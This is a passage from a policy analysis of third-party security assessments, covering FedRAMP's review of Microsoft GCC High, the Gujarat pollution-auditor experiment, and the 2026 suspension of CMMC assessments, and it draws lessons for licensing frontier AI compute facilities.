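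Microsoft's payments to its assessors do not explain the missing diagrams, because FedRAMP's reviewers, who did not depend on Microsoft for money, could not get them either. Some of Microsoft's services are built on decades-old code, and people involved in building cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map them. FedRAMP had also become stricter. Around the time the application arrived, GAO had found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorized many incomplete packages.

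FedRAMP had known of the assessors' concerns since 2020, and two teams of its own reviewers reached much the same view, so the way assessors are paid doesn't explain the final decision either. The second team's stated reason for approving the product, in its summary, was that refusing would affect the agencies already using it. Rogers also had a personal stake, because she had approved GCC High and would have taken much of the blame for a serious hack. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the decisions about GCC High.

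The Trump administration cut FedRAMP's staff and budget in 2025, leaving roughly two dozen employees and $10 million a year. Those cuts came too late to have caused the authorization, and they mainly affect whether anyone checks that Microsoft keeps to its conditions. But FedRAMP was short of people long before that. Over three and a half years, it spent 480 hours on the review, the equivalent of 12 weeks' work for one full-time reviewer.

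The company's payment to its assessor may have mattered most at the beginning. If an official report had stated in early 2020 that the assessor could not get the information it needed, the Justice Department might have waited, and the product might not have spread so far before FedRAMP finished its review. There is no way to know, because the department also did its own evaluation and was satisfied. For a compute license, it would be safer to finish the review before the facility starts training or running frontier models, because shutting down a busy site would be at least as hard as taking away an agency's email.

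### An experiment with pollution auditors

The GCC High case cannot show what the assessors would have written if someone else had paid them. An experiment can test how the source of payment affects what assessors report, and *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes one run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

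Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

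The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
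- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution under both systems.

Auditors under the old system had been inventing results. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The invented readings clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the standard was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks.

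The new rules cut that gap to about 5 points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the control group. A few very dirty control plants account for part of that difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings that met the standard barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

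Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each part. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the control group reported more accurately after an unexpected recheck, which suggests that both measures may have helped. They tentatively put the package's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

### Why security is harder to recheck than pollution

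A pollution reading is a number that another team can check ten days later with the same equipment. But security assessors often have to interpret a requirement, as DIBCAC's dispute with the inspector general showed, so a different answer from a second team would not prove that the first was dishonest. The company may also have fixed the problem between the two visits.

The misconduct in Gujarat was also cruder than anything alleged about GCC High. Many of the pollution auditors skipped the work, whereas Coalfire and Kratos reportedly asked for information and could not get it. Higher fees and random rechecks are good remedies for skipped work, but they may do less when an assessor works hard and still gives in to a powerful client.

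Gujarat's regulator was willing to act on unfavorable findings, and in the year before the study it disconnected the utilities of roughly 10% of the plants at least once. FedRAMP had many unfavorable findings about GCC High but did not feel able to refuse it authorization, so more honest reports might have changed little by 2024.

Unlike polluters, AI companies have their own reason to want good security, because they lose something valuable if a thief copies their model weights. An operator may therefore welcome an honest assessment but want to keep it private and give the licensing agency a more favorable one, especially if a bad result would delay a training run.

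Despite these differences, the experiment shows that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can badly distort reports, even when the auditors are certified and can lose their certification. We cannot infer from it how large the distortion is in CMMC or FedRAMP. The Pentagon could find out more by randomly assigning assessors to some contractors, letting others choose their own, and having DIBCAC recheck a sample from both groups.

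### When one client is most of the market

A contractor that is unhappy with its C3PAO can switch to another, but it is usually one client among many. A C3PAO with 40 similar clients would lose 2.5% of its revenue if one left. An assessor of frontier compute facilities could lose a larger share if one company left, because a few dozen facilities may belong to only about ten companies.

If three assessors each covered 12 of 36 facilities, and the largest operator used one of them for all eight of its sites, that operator would supply two thirds of the assessor's licensing income. The assessor could lose most of this business over a single harsh report. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell cloud services to the government, so an assessor that upset one of them over a compute license could lose that company's FedRAMP assessments as well.

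The government's threats would be weaker in such a small market. Under FedRAMP's 2023 standards, an assessor that lost its recognition had to meet the accreditor's requirements for at least a year before applying again, according to the law firm DWT (2023). A licensing agency with only three assessors would hesitate to withdraw recognition from one, since it would lose a third of its capacity. The assessor would know that the agency could not easily replace it, but that its client could.

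A small market could make assessors more careful, but probably not careful enough without oversight. An operator with only three firms to choose from cannot shop around for long, and everyone would remember which firm had approved a site from which hackers later stole model weights. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but say recent American experience shows it is not enough without oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies, a handful of firms whose judgments came into question in the financial crisis. Reputation would probably have even less effect on assessors of AI facilities, because the public may never learn that model weights were stolen.

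### Changing who chooses and who pays

The most direct remedy is for the licensing agency to assign the assessor. An operator could object to a particular firm for a stated reason, such as the firm's work for a competitor, but could not dismiss it for being strict. Gujarat easily found willing auditors, partly because the new scheme paid them more.

Assigning assessors to operators would require a stricter rule on consulting by assessors than CMMC has. If there were only four qualified assessors, an operator could hire the two toughest as consultants and so disqualify them from assessing it. A licensing agency could prevent this by forbidding its assessors to advise any operator of a frontier compute facility. Some good firms would then choose consulting, which may pay more, so the assessment fee would have to be high enough to compete.

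Pooled fees would fit well with assigning assessors to operators. Each operator would pay the agency a set amount per facility, and the agency would pay the assessors. A pool alone would achieve little, because operators that could still choose their assessors would choose lenient ones. Charging in advance has the same weakness. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment up front, but companies that wanted ratings still chose which rating agency to use.

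A pool would also let the agency see what assessments cost. In Gujarat, the low price was an early sign that auditors were not doing the work. After public comment, FedRAMP (2026) decided not to request, store or publish assessors' prices. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep prices private, but FedRAMP has given up an easy way to spot assessments that are too cheap to be thorough.

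Neither measure would stop an operator from punishing an assessor by withdrawing other work. The agency could require assessors to disclose all their income from operators and their parent companies, and could refuse to assign a firm that depended heavily on one of them. A complete ban on other business might leave no qualified assessors, because there are so few firms and they have so many connections.

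### Rotation and repeat checks

Rotation requires the operator to change assessors after a set period. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its audits were still badly distorted. An auditor who has to leave one plant still wants the next one to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. A new assessor may notice what the last one missed, so rotation has some value if the agency makes the assignments.

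Changing assessors every year would waste a lot of effort at a complicated site. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it surely would at a frontier compute facility. A single term of about three years seems sensible. If three assessors rotated, though, each would return six years after its term ended, so it might still avoid offending an operator it expected to assess again.

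Repeat checks look more promising. CMMC lets the Pentagon order a new assessment when somebody raises doubts about a certificate, but the Gujarat rechecks were random, so auditors could not avoid them by making sure nobody complained. A government team or a second private firm could do the rechecks.

With so few facilities, it would be better to recheck part of every assessment than to repeat a fifth of the assessments in full. Suppose a license had 110 requirements, as CMMC Level 2 does, and the second team rechecked 22 of them at random. If the assessor had wrongly passed one requirement, the recheck would have a 20% chance of including it, and if it had wrongly passed five, the chance of including at least one would be about 68%. The second team might still misjudge what it saw, but an assessor that routinely passed unmet requirements would run a considerable risk of being caught.

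The second team would need to work from evidence collected during the original visit and protected by digital fingerprints like CMMC's. Otherwise, the operator could quietly fix a problem before the second team arrived. Gujarat's practice of paying assessors for accuracy would be harder to copy, because three assessors are too few to rank reliably and a bonus for each weakness found would reward trivial complaints.

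### A duty to report directly

The GCC High assessors reportedly told FedRAMP one thing in private and recommended another in their official reports. If assessors sent their findings straight to the licensing agency, the law could also require them to write down anything they told the agency privately and send the operator a copy. The operator could then answer the criticism, and the official deciding on the license could cite it.

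CMMC already requires assessors to report their results objectively, completely, clearly and accurately. A general duty like this is easy to satisfy on paper when the problem is missing information. A compute license should therefore let assessors report that they could not tell whether a requirement was met, instead of only pass or fail. They would have to list what they asked for, when they asked and what they received. The operator would not get a license until it supplied the missing evidence. Under this rule, Microsoft's missing diagrams would have counted against it from the first assessment, and FedRAMP would not have had to spend years proving that they mattered.

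An assessor that reported directly to the agency could still lose the client afterwards, so direct reporting would work best if the agency also assigned assessors to operators. A confidential channel would still be useful for employees who wanted to report their own firm for softening their findings. The agency could respond by rechecking other sites the firm had assessed.

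## Assessor shortages and the 2026 suspension of mandatory assessments

A licensing agency would need enough assessors to assign them, rotate them and recheck their work. CMMC did not have enough to certify every company that would eventually need certification, and the Pentagon gave this as one reason for suspending mandatory outside assessments in July 2026. Yet the existing assessors appear to have had too little work in the months before the suspension.

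### Assessors and the companies that would need them

By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs, according to figures that Pentagon officials gave GAO. Another 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's assessment of their own networks and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them. There were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team, and 1,339 certified professionals who could assist them.

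Nobody knows exactly how many companies would need a Level 2 certificate. The CMMC program rule of 2024 put the number at about 76,000, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026). The acquisition rule of September 2025, which wrote CMMC into contracts, put it at about 118,000. Both rules assumed that roughly 35% of companies would need an outside assessment, but the first applied that share to about 221,000 companies and the second to about 338,000. The 35% is a guess, because the Pentagon could not say which of its contractors held CUI.

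*Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the Pentagon defended the suspension by comparing roughly 100,000 companies with roughly 100 assessors. The comparison overstates the shortage because the 100 are firms, and in December 2025 there were about seven certified assessors for each firm.

### What 633 assessors could do in a year

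If assessors work in teams of three, and each team spends 48 weeks a year solely on assessments that take four weeks each, the 633 assessors can complete about 2,500 assessments a year (211 teams completing 12 each). If 80,000 companies need a new certificate every three years, they need about 27,000 assessments a year, more than ten times as many.

All of these inputs are assumptions. CMMC requires only two certified assessors on a team, and a small company with a simple network may not need four weeks. On the other hand, many assessors also do consulting or other security work.

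| Assumptions | Assessments a year | Share of the 27,000 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of three, four weeks, half of working time | 1,266 | 5% |
| Teams of three, four weeks, full time | 2,532 | 9% |
| Teams of two, four weeks, full time | 3,480 | 13% |
| Teams of three, two weeks, full time | 5,064 | 19% |
| Teams of two, two weeks, full time | 6,960 | 26% |

With teams of two, the number of lead assessors limits capacity, because 290 leads can run only 290 teams. Even in the table's most generous row, assessors could meet only about a quarter of the need, or less than a fifth if the 118,000 estimate is right.

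The basic calculation seems somewhat pessimistic, given the assessors' actual output. By McLaughlin and Rishikof's count, they issued 279 new Level 2 certificates in June 2026, a rate of more than 3,300 a year. Some of the difference may come from assessors who qualified after December.

Output was also growing quickly, from 123 certificates in November 2025. Certifying 76,000 companies every three years would take about 2,100 certificates a month. Output would have reached that level in 2033 if it had kept rising by 22 certificates a month, its average increase over that period, or around the end of 2027 if it had kept rising by 12% a month. The earlier date is a year before the Pentagon planned to apply CMMC to every contract. Eight months of data is too little to show which path was more likely, but rapid growth would have become harder to sustain because every new assessor needs three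 years of cybersecurity experience.

### Why assessors had time to spare

McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that there was no shortage of assessors. From November 2025 through June 2026, assessors issued 1,666 new Level 2 certificates. McLaughlin and Rishikof estimate that assessors could have issued about 2,939 while working at half capacity, and they call the difference of more than 1,200 certificates unused capacity.

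They do not explain how they estimated capacity, and counting certificates leaves out the assessments that companies failed. In the Merrill Research survey of May 2026, only 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside review passed on the first try. If CMMC assessments had the same pass rate, and companies that failed kept trying until they passed, 1,666 certificates would have taken about 2,640 assessments. Failed attempts could account for most of the gap. Assessors would still have had the other half of their estimated capacity to spare, so McLaughlin and Rishikof are probably right that there was slack.

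One explanation for the slack is that contractors were not ready, so they would have gained little from booking an assessor. Contractors in the Merrill survey gave themselves an average score of +51, but even a conditional certificate requires at least 88. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, Ramish and Prince (2026) report that small businesses and newer suppliers told them many are still far from full compliance.

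Companies that were ready also had good reasons to wait. Few contracts required a certificate before November 2026, and a company that got one a year early would have used up a third of the certificate's three-year term before needing it. The Pentagon had already overhauled the program once, so some companies may also have doubted that it would keep to its date, and it did not.

It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. If most companies were waiting, bookings should have surged in the autumn of 2026, but the suspension came first. The Pentagon could have checked its own records, which hold both self-assessment scores and certificates. If many companies had passing scores but no certificate, that would have suggested they were waiting, although some of those scores would have been wrong.

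McLaughlin and Rishikof's figures do not show that the assessors could have handled the full program. If half their capacity was a little over 400 assessments a month, their full capacity would be around 10,000 a year, well short of the roughly 25,000 a year needed for 76,000 companies. Some assessors could easily have been idle in 2026 even if companies would have faced a long queue by 2028.

The two authors make a better point about the pace of the rollout. The Pentagon had projected that about 500 companies would get certified in the first year, and the authors write that assessors had completed roughly five times that many assessments by June. The 1,666 certificates are just over three times the projection, so the larger figure presumably includes assessments from before November 2025. By either count, the program was ahead of schedule when the Pentagon suspended it. But even 2,500 certificates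 would cover only about 3% of the 76,000 companies.

### FedRAMP's queue formed inside the government

Cloud companies seeking FedRAMP authorization also faced long waits, but mostly for agency sponsors and FedRAMP's own reviewers, not for private assessors.

FedRAMP approved about 27 services a year in its first 13 years, then a total of around 200 in the next two years or less, up to November 2026.

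Only 39 of those used the 20x route, which does not require a sponsor, so at least 160 must have come through the older route. FedRAMP therefore seems to have shortened its queue mainly by processing ordinary applications faster, even while losing staff. Some of that speed probably came from dropping work that added little, though some may have come from reviewing applications less closely, as in the second review of Microsoft's GCC High.

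Training more private assessors would therefore not help a licensing agency if their reports then waited for an official's review. CMMC avoids that delay because the C3PAO grants the certificate itself, so the program depends entirely on having enough assessors.

### GAO's warning in March 2026

GAO published its review of CMMC four months before the suspension. It found that the Pentagon's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy but only partly covered the seventh, which was to identify outside factors that could make the program fail. One of these was whether private firms would train enough assessors. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed such factors because the Pentagon did not control them, and that they had not known they needed to document them.

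The officials planned to manage any shortage with waivers. A January 2025 memo allowed senior acquisition officials to excuse a contract from some or all of the CMMC assessment requirements. The memo advised against waivers for work that only companies with security clearances could do, so those companies' subcontractors would still have to find an assessor. GAO replied that waivers would not address the cause of a shortage, and warned that granting them too often could defeat the program's purpose of verifying security.

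If companies needed 25,000 assessments in a year and assessors could do only 5,000, officials would have to waive the requirement for four out of five companies or stop doing business with them. The companies with waivers would return to self-attestation, even though no one had announced a change of policy.

GAO also found that the Pentagon had barely begun to train its own staff. The CMMC program office wanted about 113,000 acquisition employees to take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had finished it. These employees decide what level of certification each contract needs. An employee who doesn't understand the levels may well choose a higher one to be safe, which would send more companies to the assessors than necessary.

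The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to document these outside factors and plan for them.

### What the Pentagon ordered in July

On July 13, 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its under secretary for acquisition, issued a memorandum each. Ramish and Prince set out the orders:

- In new contracts, officials could require only self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2.
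- In open solicitations, they had to remove requirements for outside assessments "as soon as practicable".
- In existing contracts, they had to remove them before extending the contract or at the next routine modification.
- Nobody could grant CMMC waivers during the review.

Davies also set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days, and the Pentagon asked companies for comments by August 14.

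The suspension covered DIBCAC's Level 3 assessments as well as the private ones at Level 2. A shortage of private assessors does not obviously explain why Level 3 was included, although a company needs a Level 2 certificate before it can seek Level 3. Companies still had to meet all the security requirements in their contracts.

The suspension therefore removed the outside check but kept CMMC's strict limits on unmet requirements. Ramish and Prince point out that this raises the risk under the False Claims Act, because more companies must now vouch for near-perfect compliance without an assessor to catch errors. They also note that the memorandum gave no instructions for subcontracts. A large contractor that already required certificates in its suppliers' contracts could apparently keep that requirement.

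On September 3 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, turned the suspension into a binding instruction to contracting officers, according to MeriTalk.

### The reasons it gave

Davies wrote in July that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed the program for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Davies also said there were too few assessors to complete the necessary evaluations by November, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

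The Pentagon gave further reasons in private. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, the Cyber AB relayed five complaints from Davies's office at a meeting of C3PAOs that week, including poorly defined CUI, outdated standards and too much attention to compliance for its own sake.

Avoiding waivers may have been another motive for the suspension. CSIS thinks the Pentagon might have had to issue a great many of them to keep its purchases moving after November, and GAO had just criticized that plan. The suspension removed the need for these waivers, but it also lifted the assessment requirement for every contractor, including those that could have passed.

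Davies also told the task force to recommend a replacement for "prohibitive, third-party compliance models", so the review began from the premise that these models were prohibitive and should be replaced.

### What security costs and what the assessment costs

Officials and contractors often use "the cost of CMMC" to mean either the cost of having an assessor check a company's security or the cost of the security itself, which contractors have to pay whether or not anyone checks.

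| What a small company pays for | Estimate | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor's fee | $31,000 | Pentagon |
| A first outside assessment, including the fee and preparation | $102,000 | Pentagon |
| All compliance costs, if it may assess itself | $388,600 | Small Business Administration |
| All compliance costs, if it needs an outside assessment | $593,800 | Small Business Administration |

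By the Small Business Administration's figures, a company would still pay about 65% of the total after the suspension. It would save the other 35%, about $205,000, which is twice the Pentagon's estimate for an outside assessment. The two agencies may be counting different things, or companies may spend more on security when they expect an outside inspection. In the second case, part of the saving would come from companies spending less on security.

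These costs are hard for a small company to recover. According to CSIS, a contractor on a fixed-price contract has to build them into future bids, and a company seeking its first defense contract has to pay before it earns anything. Large contractors also began demanding Level 2 from suppliers that did not handle CUI, in case they needed to share some later, so a machine shop could face the full cost without handling any CUI.

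Grants would be one answer. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already run programs that can help pay for CMMC preparation, and a proposed provision in the 2027 defense bill would create a $50 million federal fund for assessments, according to Pillsbury. At $102,000 each, that would pay for about 490 assessments, so the fund would have to be many times larger to make a difference across the industry.

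### What companies told the task force

Davies said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half favored the pause and some level of reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. More than 3,000 people had also attended meetings around the country. The responses are useful evidence of what bothers contractors but a poor measure of how many support the suspension, because companies chose whether to reply and those with complaints had more reason to.

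Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays a late-October Federal News Network report on the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. Most of these problems come from the security standard and the government's own labeling of documents, so suspending the assessments does not fix them.

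Many of the organizations that replied had a financial interest in the answer. The Cyber AB, which exists to oversee outside assessments, wrote that there is "absolutely no substitute" for them. Redspin sells CMMC assessments and advice, and its *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026) proposed keeping independent checks for the riskier information and contracts. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 small and medium contractors, suggested smaller assessment teams or a better-designed self-assessment. According to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026), universities, which do defense research but do not sell security services, asked for more flexible requirements and more help from Pentagon experts.

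### The case for the suspension

If the Pentagon had gone ahead with mandatory assessments in November, some companies with good security would have lost contracts because they could not get an assessor in time. The Pentagon would have lost suppliers it needed without hindering its enemies. Small companies would have suffered most, since a large contractor can pay more for an early appointment and survive a missed bid.

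Davies objected to assessments at a single point in time and also complained that CMMC did not cover how to keep a production line running through a cyberattack. This is a serious gap for a department that depends on factories for its ammunition.

A pause was also politically easier before the deadline than after it, because once companies without a certificate had started losing contracts, those that had paid for one would have fought harder to keep the rule.

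### The case against it

The suspension stopped mandatory assessments of companies whose own assurances had already proved unreliable. McLaughlin and Rishikof note that the two memoranda discuss burdens and red tape at length without mentioning China, Russia or espionage, although CMMC was created in response to the theft of military technology. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, similarly argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) for improving the program without loosening the standard.

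McLaughlin and Rishikof also doubt that the suspension was legal. The Pentagon created CMMC through two formal rules, after public notice and comment, and both are still in force. They concede that the Pentagon could probably slow the rollout, because the program rule already provided for phases, but they think ordering officials to strip requirements out of existing contracts may need a new round of public comment. They consider the ban on waivers the clearest defect, because the rule lets senior officials decide each waiver request on its merits. Even if a court agreed with them, its ruling might help only the companies that sued.

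The suspension was most unfair to the companies that had prepared on time. They had spent money on assessments and better security to meet the Pentagon's deadline, and competitors who did nothing can now bid on equal terms. The decision was "definitely a surprise" to the head of CyberSheath, which sells CMMC services, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). More companies will wait to see whether the Pentagon enforces its next deadline before they prepare for it.

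The Pentagon had a reasonable case for delay, but a weak one for suspending every outside assessment. It could have kept them for contracts involving the most sensitive information and extended them to other contracts as the number of assessors grew. Assessors had spare time in the summer of 2026, so they could probably have handled a requirement limited to a few thousand companies.

### Where CMMC stands in December 2026

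The task force's 60 days ended on September 11. It has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems describes the short-term steps as more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. The medium-term steps include giving credit for work done under other security standards, changing the time allowed for closing some gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171.

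The task force has also discussed restarting mandatory outside assessments on a narrower basis. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have adopted any of these options or set a new date to replace the original one, November 10. Contractors still assess themselves, and DIBCAC can still visit selected companies.

### Causes that came from scale and causes that came from the deadline

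Much of CMMC's trouble came from the number and size of the companies it covered. A few hundred assessors could not visit 76,000 companies every three years, and many of those companies could not easily afford an assessment. Inconsistent labeling of documents across so many contracts added to the burden. A compute license that covered only a few dozen wealthy operators would avoid most of these problems.

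The deadline caused other problems, which did not depend on the number of companies. The Pentagon chose a date before it knew how many assessors there would be. Its only plan for a shortage was waivers, and it had barely started training the officials who would apply the requirements. Assessors needed customers to justify hiring, but companies had little reason to seek assessments until the deadline arrived. A licensing agency with 36 facilities could make the same mistakes, and if it had no qualified assessors when its law took effect, none of those facilities would have an assessment.

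If the agency missed its own deadline, it would also have worse choices than the Pentagon. It would have to shut down working facilities or let them run unchecked, whereas the Pentagon could postpone CMMC and keep buying parts from contractors that were no less secure than before.

Making the start date depend on assessor capacity would be safer. The law could require the agency to publish the standard first, then approve assessors and have them test it at one or two volunteer sites. The requirement would take effect a fixed time after the agency confirmed that the assessors were ready. Operators might then delay the trial, so the law would also need a latest start date, after which government inspectors would do any assessments that private firms could not.

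Assessors would need time to retrain when the standard changed. Officials at the Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that updating their courses and exams for a new version of CMMC's requirements could take up to a year. NIST published Revision 3 of its standard in May 2024, and more than two years later CMMC still uses Revision 2. Methods for attacking and defending AI systems change much faster than CMMC's requirements do. If the agency rewrote its standard every year and retraining took a year, its assessors would always be checking facilities against the previous year's version.

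The agency could also avoid the recurring queues that CMMC's deadline would have created. Companies that received three-year certificates in the same autumn would all need new ones three years later. With a few dozen sites, the agency could give each operator a different renewal date.

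## What a passed assessment shows about security

Spreading out renewals and training more assessors would let a licensing agency issue certificates on time, but the agency would still need to know whether the certified facilities are hard to break into. "Compliance doesn't equal security", the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference on September 9, 2026, according to DefenseScoop. Few security specialists would disagree. A certificate is still some evidence of security, though, and how much depends on which of these claims someone takes it to support:

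- The company had the required controls on the day the assessor looked.
- Those controls still work.
- Those controls would stop a particular attacker.

A CMMC assessment is a fair test of the security controls a contractor had in place on the day it was assessed. A licensing agency would care more about whether those controls still work and which attackers they would stop.

### How a login can pass and still fail

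Suppose an assessor visits a company in March to check multifactor authentication. The assessor reads the policy, inspects the settings and watches two employees log in with a password and a code from a phone app. The control is in place, so the company passes.

In June a technician exempts one account from the login code so that an automatic backup can run overnight, and then forgets about it. Anyone who steals that account's password can now log in, although the certificate remains valid for almost three more years.

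Suppose instead that the technician never made that exemption, and every account still requires a code. An attacker could send an engineer a link to a fake login page that passes the engineer's password and code to the real site within seconds, letting the attacker in. A physical security key would stop this attack because it checks the site's address before responding. But even with a key, malicious software on the engineer's laptop could take over the session after a genuine login, and a bribed engineer could log in and copy the files.

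### Systems outside the boundary

The company itself specifies which systems are in scope before a CMMC assessment starts. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sorts equipment into five groups, and assessors examine some groups much more closely than others.

| Equipment | What the assessor does at Level 2 | What DIBCAC does at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds or handles CUI | Checks all 110 requirements | Checks all 24 extra requirements and samples the 110 |
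| Protects other equipment in scope | Checks the relevant requirements | Checks the relevant extra requirements and samples the 110 |
| Could hold CUI but is not meant to | Reads the security plan, with a limited check if something looks wrong | Treats it as if it held CUI |
| Hard to secure fully, such as factory machinery and test equipment | Reads the security plan | Checks all 24 extra requirements and samples the 110 |
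| Cannot hold CUI and does not protect anything that does | Nothing | Nothing |

There are good reasons for the lighter checks. A 20-year-old milling machine may be unable to run modern security software, and a small company could not afford to replace it. Under the rule, limited checks also must not materially add to the length or cost of an assessment. But an attacker can break into whichever machine is easiest and move from there to the others.

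Plenty of data center equipment would receive the least scrutiny at Level 2. Computers control the cooling, power and doors, and outside suppliers often maintain them remotely. If a cooling controller shares a network with the machines that administer the training cluster, a thief who breaks into the controller can use it to try to reach those machines and, through them, the model weights. The CMMC rule mentions factory equipment but mostly directs Level 2 assessors not to assess it, which partly supports Davies's complaint that CMMC neglects production lines.

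A company with a perfect score can also have gaps inside the boundary. If a company has a problem it cannot fix and describes it in its security plan, along with any measures that reduce the risk, the assessor has to mark the requirement as met. The assessor must do the same for temporary problems that the company is tracking and making progress on. These allowances keep companies from failing over things they cannot change, but two companies with the perfect score of 110 may have quite different weaknesses.

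For a compute license, the agency should set the assessment boundary itself. The boundary should include every system that can read the model weights and any system that can reach one of those, even if it only controls cooling. An operator that wanted to exclude a system would have to show that no such connection exists.

### Three years between visits

Security controls lapse as people change things, and even a very low failure rate adds up over a three-year certificate. Suppose each of 110 controls has a 0.5% chance of lapsing in any month, and nobody notices when one does. About six would have lapsed after one year, and about 18 after three. Most companies would catch some of these, so the real number should be lower.

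Businesses that handle card payments must follow a common security standard, PCI DSS, and Verizon has published regular reports on how many of them keep to it between full assessments. In the 2015 report, 80% failed these interim checks, according to Digital Transactions. Verizon wrote that passing a full assessment proved only that a company could "demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the selected sample" of systems. In the 2018 report, 47.5% had not kept up every control, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. Full compliance fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

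A company fails this test if a single control lapses, so many of the failures may have been minor. The mix of companies also probably changed from year to year, which makes the trend less reliable than the general level. Still, in each of these years a large share of companies had stopped meeting a standard they were supposed to meet all the time. Card assessments usually take place every year, while CMMC allows three years between assessments.

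Many CMMC requirements also call for an activity "periodically" within the three years, and the company may choose any interval up to a year, according to eCFR. A company could therefore do an important check each January and remain compliant while a problem that began in February went unnoticed for 11 months.

Davies wants checks to be continuous and to keep up with "the pace of the threat". That is a sensible aim, but suspending outside assessments has not brought the Pentagon closer to it, because self-assessments follow the same three-year cycle.

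### A standard from 2020

CMMC still uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, published in February 2020, and an assessment guide from June 2018. The CMMC rule names these editions, so Revision 3 will not apply until the Pentagon amends the rule.

Revision 3 adds a group of requirements on supply-chain risk, according to *The DoD said this was out of scope* (2026), a podcast from Summit 7, a company that sells CMMC services. An attacker may find it easier to tamper with a supplier's software than to break into the company that installs it. CMMC includes requirements aimed at supply-chain risk only at Level 3.

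For most defense contractors, the age of the standard is probably a minor problem. The companies in the inspector general's audits had weak passwords and security flaws left unfixed for months. Revision 2 covers both, so these companies would have failed under either edition.

It would matter more at a frontier compute facility, where the basics should be in place and attackers would look for newer methods. Davies herself warned of attacks using frontier AI models "at speed, at scale that we've never seen before". Revision 2 lets each company set its own deadline for fixing known flaws. A 30-day deadline may have been reasonable in 2020, but it is far too long if an attacker's software can exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery.

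A fixed edition lets operators and assessors know exactly what to prepare for. A license could keep a stable standard for things that change slowly, such as vetting staff and controlling entry. The agency could then issue short, urgent requirements for new methods of attack, each with its own deadline, so assessors would need to learn one new item at a time instead of a whole new edition.

### What Level 3 adds against state hackers

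CMMC's Level 2 protects documents that thousands of companies hold, and it would be unreasonable to expect a small manufacturer to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Level 3 is meant for such attackers, and the Pentagon chose its 24 extra requirements from a NIST list of 35, according to GAO. The 24 include these:

- Staff watch the network around the clock, and a response team can deploy within 24 hours.
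- Specialists actively hunt for intruders who have got past the existing defenses.
- Automated tools keep an inventory of equipment and find anything misconfigured or unauthorized.
- The company protects its systems if it learns something worrying about an employee with access.
- The company hires or employs experts to try to break in at least once a year.
- The company isolates systems from each other, physically or through software.

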